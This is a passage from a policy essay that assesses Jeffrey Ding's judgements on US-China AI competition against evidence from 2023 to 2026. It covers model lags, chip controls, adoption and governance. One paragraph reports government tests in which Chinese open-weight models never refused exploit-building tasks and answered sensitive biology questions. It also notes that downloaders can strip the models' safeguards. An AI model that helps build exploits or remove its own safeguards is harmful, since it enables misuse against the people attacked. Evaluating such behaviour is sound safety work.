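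Anthropic agrees with Ding that having the best models is not enough, and it lists domestic adoption as one of four "fronts" of the competition. But it ranks the models' intelligence first, partly because it thinks better models lead to wider adoption.

Ding replied about two weeks later in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He noted that people in the field had been predicting human-level AI within two years since he joined it in 2017. His book had found that more than ten general-purpose technologies spread slowly. Armed forces were no quicker to adopt such technologies. In *Research*, Ding summarises a paper he wrote with Allan Dafoe, which found that electricity's military effects were broad and delayed. According to the newsletter, these effects took decades to appear and were mainly in communications, transport and logistics rather than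 in weapons.

He also rejected the idea that China would be better at using AI. He wrote that Chinese firms adopt cloud computing at half the rate of American firms, and that China's armed forces share less technology, staff and infrastructure with civilian industry than American forces do.

Ding conceded that AI "could be different" from earlier technologies, especially if AI systems speed up both their own development and their spread. He tried to qualify this with an example from OpenAI, where three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents worked and checking the results. If three specialists had to change so much, Ding argued, an entire economy or army would need far longer to adapt.

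The example also supports the opposing view, since the three engineers did reorganise their work and build the product. A reader who admired the book commented under the post that, apart from one sentence, Ding had dismissed the possibility of self-improving AI. The criticism is fair. Past technologies spread slowly largely because people had to learn to apply them, and if AI can do much of that work itself, the history of electricity is a weaker guide. Ding's example shows that people still had to reorganise their work around the AI, but it doesn't show that this will take decades.

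Some military uses may not need wide diffusion. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A small government team could exploit such flaws just as quickly. Ding had told both the commission and the Senate committee that his argument had "less bearing" on military power, where it may be right to focus on who invents first. Anthropic's case is therefore strongest for cyberattacks, which a few specialists can carry out. Economic growth depends on millions of firms, so Ding's case is strongest there.

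### What the dispute means for chip controls

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic wants it to go further by stopping smuggling, closing Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres and tightening limits on chipmaking equipment. If AI will transform economies and armies by 2028, delaying China by one or two years could be decisive.

If the main effects are ten or more years away, a short delay is worth less and the side effects matter more. Ding worries that controls encourage China to make its own advanced chips and lead suppliers to reorganise so that future controls no longer reach them. Anthropic sees little evidence of this. China was spending heavily on chips before the controls began, and Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026,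 and 2% in 2027. Those figures are good evidence against Ding's concern for the next two years, but much weaker evidence about the mid-2030s, the period he is worried about.

Ding also expects tighter controls to undermine cooperation with China on AI safety, while Anthropic thinks China will be more willing to cooperate if the United States has a large lead.

There may still be a case for chip controls even if AI spreads slowly in China. Companies need chips both to train AI models and to run them for customers, so a lasting shortage would also slow the spread of AI through China's economy. By Ding's theory, that could hurt China more than being late with a new model. Whether it did would depend on how soon China could make enough chips of its own.

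## How the judgements compare with the evidence to 2026

### How far behind are Chinese models?

In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Ding said that Chinese laboratories had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He thought OpenAI and DeepMind were freer to experiment than laboratories at companies like Alibaba and Tencent, which had to meet commercial targets and so funded an approach only after someone else had shown that it worked.

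The lag since then has been much shorter. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmark results into one score, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, and that the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Every frontier model in that period was American. The scores are rough, however. Epoch gave Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, 145 points with a margin from 140 to 153, which includes the 152 points it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released that December.

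The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. It published the results below in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Chinese model | Date | American model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | tested April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall | released June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 6 months |
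| GLM-5.2, cyber tasks only | released June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months |

CAISI used a method from exam scoring, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale, and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times DeepSeek's.

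DeepSeek's own results put its model only about two months behind. This differs from CAISI's estimate because of the choice of tests. On one public mathematics benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. Although CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, its estimate is the better one because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and developers cannot train a model on tests they have never seen.

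The same problem affects gaps given as percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's AI Index. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. Two models that score near the top of a test will be only a few per cent apart, however long one took to catch up.

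In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at coding the visible parts of websites. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found it far behind the best American models at hacking. In 41 tasks that involved attacking a browser's software, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step break-in, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the American models.

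None of these assessments covers GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in the year. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be as long as nine months. Four to nine months is a fair range for late 2026, and even nine months is half of Ding's lower figure. Ding measured how long it took to match one model and did not forecast the next gap, but anyone who used his figure as a forecast overestimated it. His explanation has held up better, since Chinese laboratories are still mostly following.

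Ding's other observations from 2023 have held up less well. He had reviewed 26 Chinese language models and found nothing like InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on people's ratings of its answers. He acknowledged that he might have missed something because his review stopped in 2022, and he thought the principle looked easy to copy. Any shortfall at the time did not keep Chinese laboratories two years behind.

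He also said that open-source methods were not available to Chinese companies "right now". That has since reversed, and Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and in July Chris McGuire ranked Kimi K3 first in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Epoch AI found the best open-weight models only four months behind the best closed ones from January 2026. China's lead does not depend on one company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasted three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

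Ding correctly expected the government to soften its draft rules on generative AI, which it did a month later. He was wrong to expect that the remaining duty to control political content would push companies away from public chatbots and towards business products. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that companies registered 238 generative AI services with the internet regulator in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, and DeepSeek's chatbot became famous worldwide. The study suggests that officials came to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media because a forbidden answer reaches one person, while a viral post reaches millions.

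### Where the four drivers stand

Ding's 2018 index showed China far behind in hardware, behind in research and investment, and ahead in data. He doubted that China would catch up in hardware soon.

The hardware judgement has held. Anthropic's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia covers two companies rather than two countries, but it fits with the great lengths Chinese developers have gone to to get American chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade records in which China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it. Estimates of China's share of the world's computing power based on legal sales are therefore probably too low.

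Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

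This evidence doesn't clearly show how well export controls work. Singer and Sheehan think the first controls, in October 2022, had a modest effect because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the limits. Since the firms still had several ways round the controls, the narrowing of the gap between 2023 and 2026 is weak evidence that controls fail. The recent delays are also weak evidence that they work, because the new rule is hard to separate from other causes. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to the rule, but the rule was only a week old, and OpenAI and Anthropic were also cutting off distillation, which Chinese developers used.

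Chinese developers have turned to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. The review found increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling models, partly to make up for the shortage of chips. Qi Lu and Kai-Fu Lee had argued that data gave China the advantage, but about nine years later Chinese developers wanted data produced by American models. Data still matter a great deal, but the kind that Ding counted, and that Lu and Lee had in mind, has not proved decisive, so Ding's guess that data might become a less important driver looks good.

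China has gained the most ground in research. According to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index, China accounts for 41% of top papers, which fits the projection Allison and Schmidt cited in 2020. The United States still produced more of the leading models, 50 to China's 30. Excellent researchers are harder to count than papers or models, so it is unclear whether the United States has kept the lead in experienced people that Ding found in 2018.

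The United States still leads China in AI funding by a wide margin. The AI Index puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, and AI investment of all kinds worldwide at $581.7 billion. Singer and Sheehan note that venture capital for AI start-ups in China fell by almost half in the year to the first quarter of 2025. Investors have since become more interested in the most successful Chinese companies. Z.ai, for example, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth $65 billion by July.

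### Who makes Chinese AI policy?

In 2018 Ding described rival ministries, companies and local governments where others saw a single planner. By 2023 he saw signs of both centralisation and decentralisation. A reform had raised the science ministry's standing in setting overall policy direction but taken away its management of research grants.

Singer and Sheehan's history mostly supports Ding. The science ministry led AI policy until early 2020, when the internet regulator took over. The economic planning commission gained ground after ChatGPT appeared, and Singer and Sheehan name no leading agency for the period since early 2025. The best example is the regulation on generative AI. In April 2023 the internet regulator published a draft that required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could have met. Chinese scholars held meetings and published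 proposed amendments, Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version in July adopted many of their suggestions.

AI Plus, a campaign announced in 2024 to bring AI into traditional industries, shows how China's central and provincial governments divide the work. In mid-2025 Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme", a slogan that leaders used to communicate their aims without assigning tasks to ministries. Liaoning, a province with a lot of heavy industry, responded with a plan for an AI industry worth RMB 100 billion by 2027. The State Council issued formal guidelines for AI Plus in August 2025, but local governments still have to carry out the campaign.

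The same study also contains evidence on the other side. From 2020 the party halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and put state representatives on some company boards. After DeepSeek's success, provincial officials reportedly began screening its would-be investors, and some employees handed in their passports. Leading AI researchers were told to avoid travelling to the United States. The study's main argument, that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak, also gives the top leadership more weight than Ding did. This cycle is based on only four periods, though, and the authors admit that the latest one, with strong AI companies and a weak economy, doesn't fit the earlier ones.

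Ding's judgement has held up in the moderate form he gave it. Many actors shape the rules and decide how to apply them, but the central leadership can still overrule any of them.

### Has safety discussion grown?

Chinese attention to AI safety has grown since the 2018 report. In 2023 Ding said that about half of roughly 20 Chinese language models he had looked at came with a section on ethics, governance or safety, mostly about bias and toxic content. He thought discussion of long-term risks was less developed than in the West. The Communist Party's leaders have since taken up AI safety. The party's July 2024 plenum called for a system to supervise it, and Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks. Around the time DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 16 Chinese companies announced safety commitments much like those that international firms had made in Seoul the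 year before. A few weeks later China launched an association, CnAISDA, that describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes.

There is more evidence that China discusses the risks of AI than that these discussions have had much effect. American and Chinese officials met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the Chinese side sent mostly diplomats and the talks stalled. China's binding rules still mostly concern content, such as the requirement since September 2025 to label AI-generated material. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) observed that concern about the risks has not stopped either the United States or China from building stronger models.

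The evidence from the models is mixed. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking and resisted attempts to hijack it better than other Chinese open-weight models did. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, and it never refused in ten tasks that involved building software exploits. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so China's strength in these models makes misuse harder to prevent.

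In 2018 Ding disputed the belief that China had little or no discussion of AI safety, and that belief is now plainly false. His 2023 view that the discussion was shallower than the Western one is harder to judge. The commitments and the new association are evidence against it, while the weak safeguards show only what two companies did.

### Is China slow to adopt AI?

Ding predicted in 2023 that AI would spread through China's economy as slowly as cloud computing and industrial robots had. Mobile payments, by contrast, had spread quickly because few people had credit cards to give up and nobody needed training to use a phone. Adapting a language model to factory work takes engineers, and he again argued that China trained too few. He recalled the university counts from his testimony as about 100 for China and 400 for the United States. The written figures are much lower, but they also show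 a large gap.

In some areas, China has adopted AI faster than Ding expected. State-owned companies and local governments rushed to install DeepSeek's models in 2025. Doctors used them to help plan treatment, hotels to answer guests' questions, and officials to look for missing people. It helps that the models are free, because a province or hospital can adapt one without paying to train its own. Stanford's AI Index also shows China leading in robots, one of Ding's two examples of slow adoption, although a national total partly reflects the size of Chinese manufacturing.

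Singer and Sheehan are cautious about the rush. The same organisations hurried to buy AI after the State Council's 2017 plan, to show that they were serving the leadership's priorities. This time, many of them had large debts. Few applications had a clear way to make money, and a shortage of chips could limit how many people could use the models.

Revenue is a more rigorous test than official announcements. Anson Ho of Epoch and Cheryl Wu of the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Ding once worked, estimated the yearly revenue of six leading Chinese AI companies. According to Stewart's summary, the six total about $11 billion, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This suggests that Chinese firms have far fewer paying customers. But it can't show that Chinese businesses use AI a tenth as much as American ones, because both totals include foreign sales, and companies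 can run open-weight models without paying the developer.

Three other kinds of figure appear often in this debate and are weaker still:

- **User counts.** Someone who opens a chatbot once can count as much as someone who works with it all day, and one person may use several. These counts also cover consumers, while Ding's argument was about businesses.
- **Official targets.** Liaoning's RMB 100 billion is an ambition for the size of an industry. It would say little about how many firms use AI even if the province met it.
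- **Output.** China's core AI industry reportedly produces more than RMB 1 trillion a year, which was the State Council's target for 2030. But this measures what AI companies sell, including exports and sales to one another, and the total depends on which companies officials count as AI companies.

A better test would ask firms of the same size and industry in both countries how often they use AI and for what. The older adoption figures from Castro and colleagues and from Ding put different countries ahead, and they are of little use for judging the adoption of language models, which businesses only began to use widely after 2022. Ding's prediction cannot be scored yet. His theory also concerns changes that take decades, so a Chinese lead in the first few years would be evidence against it but would not disprove it.
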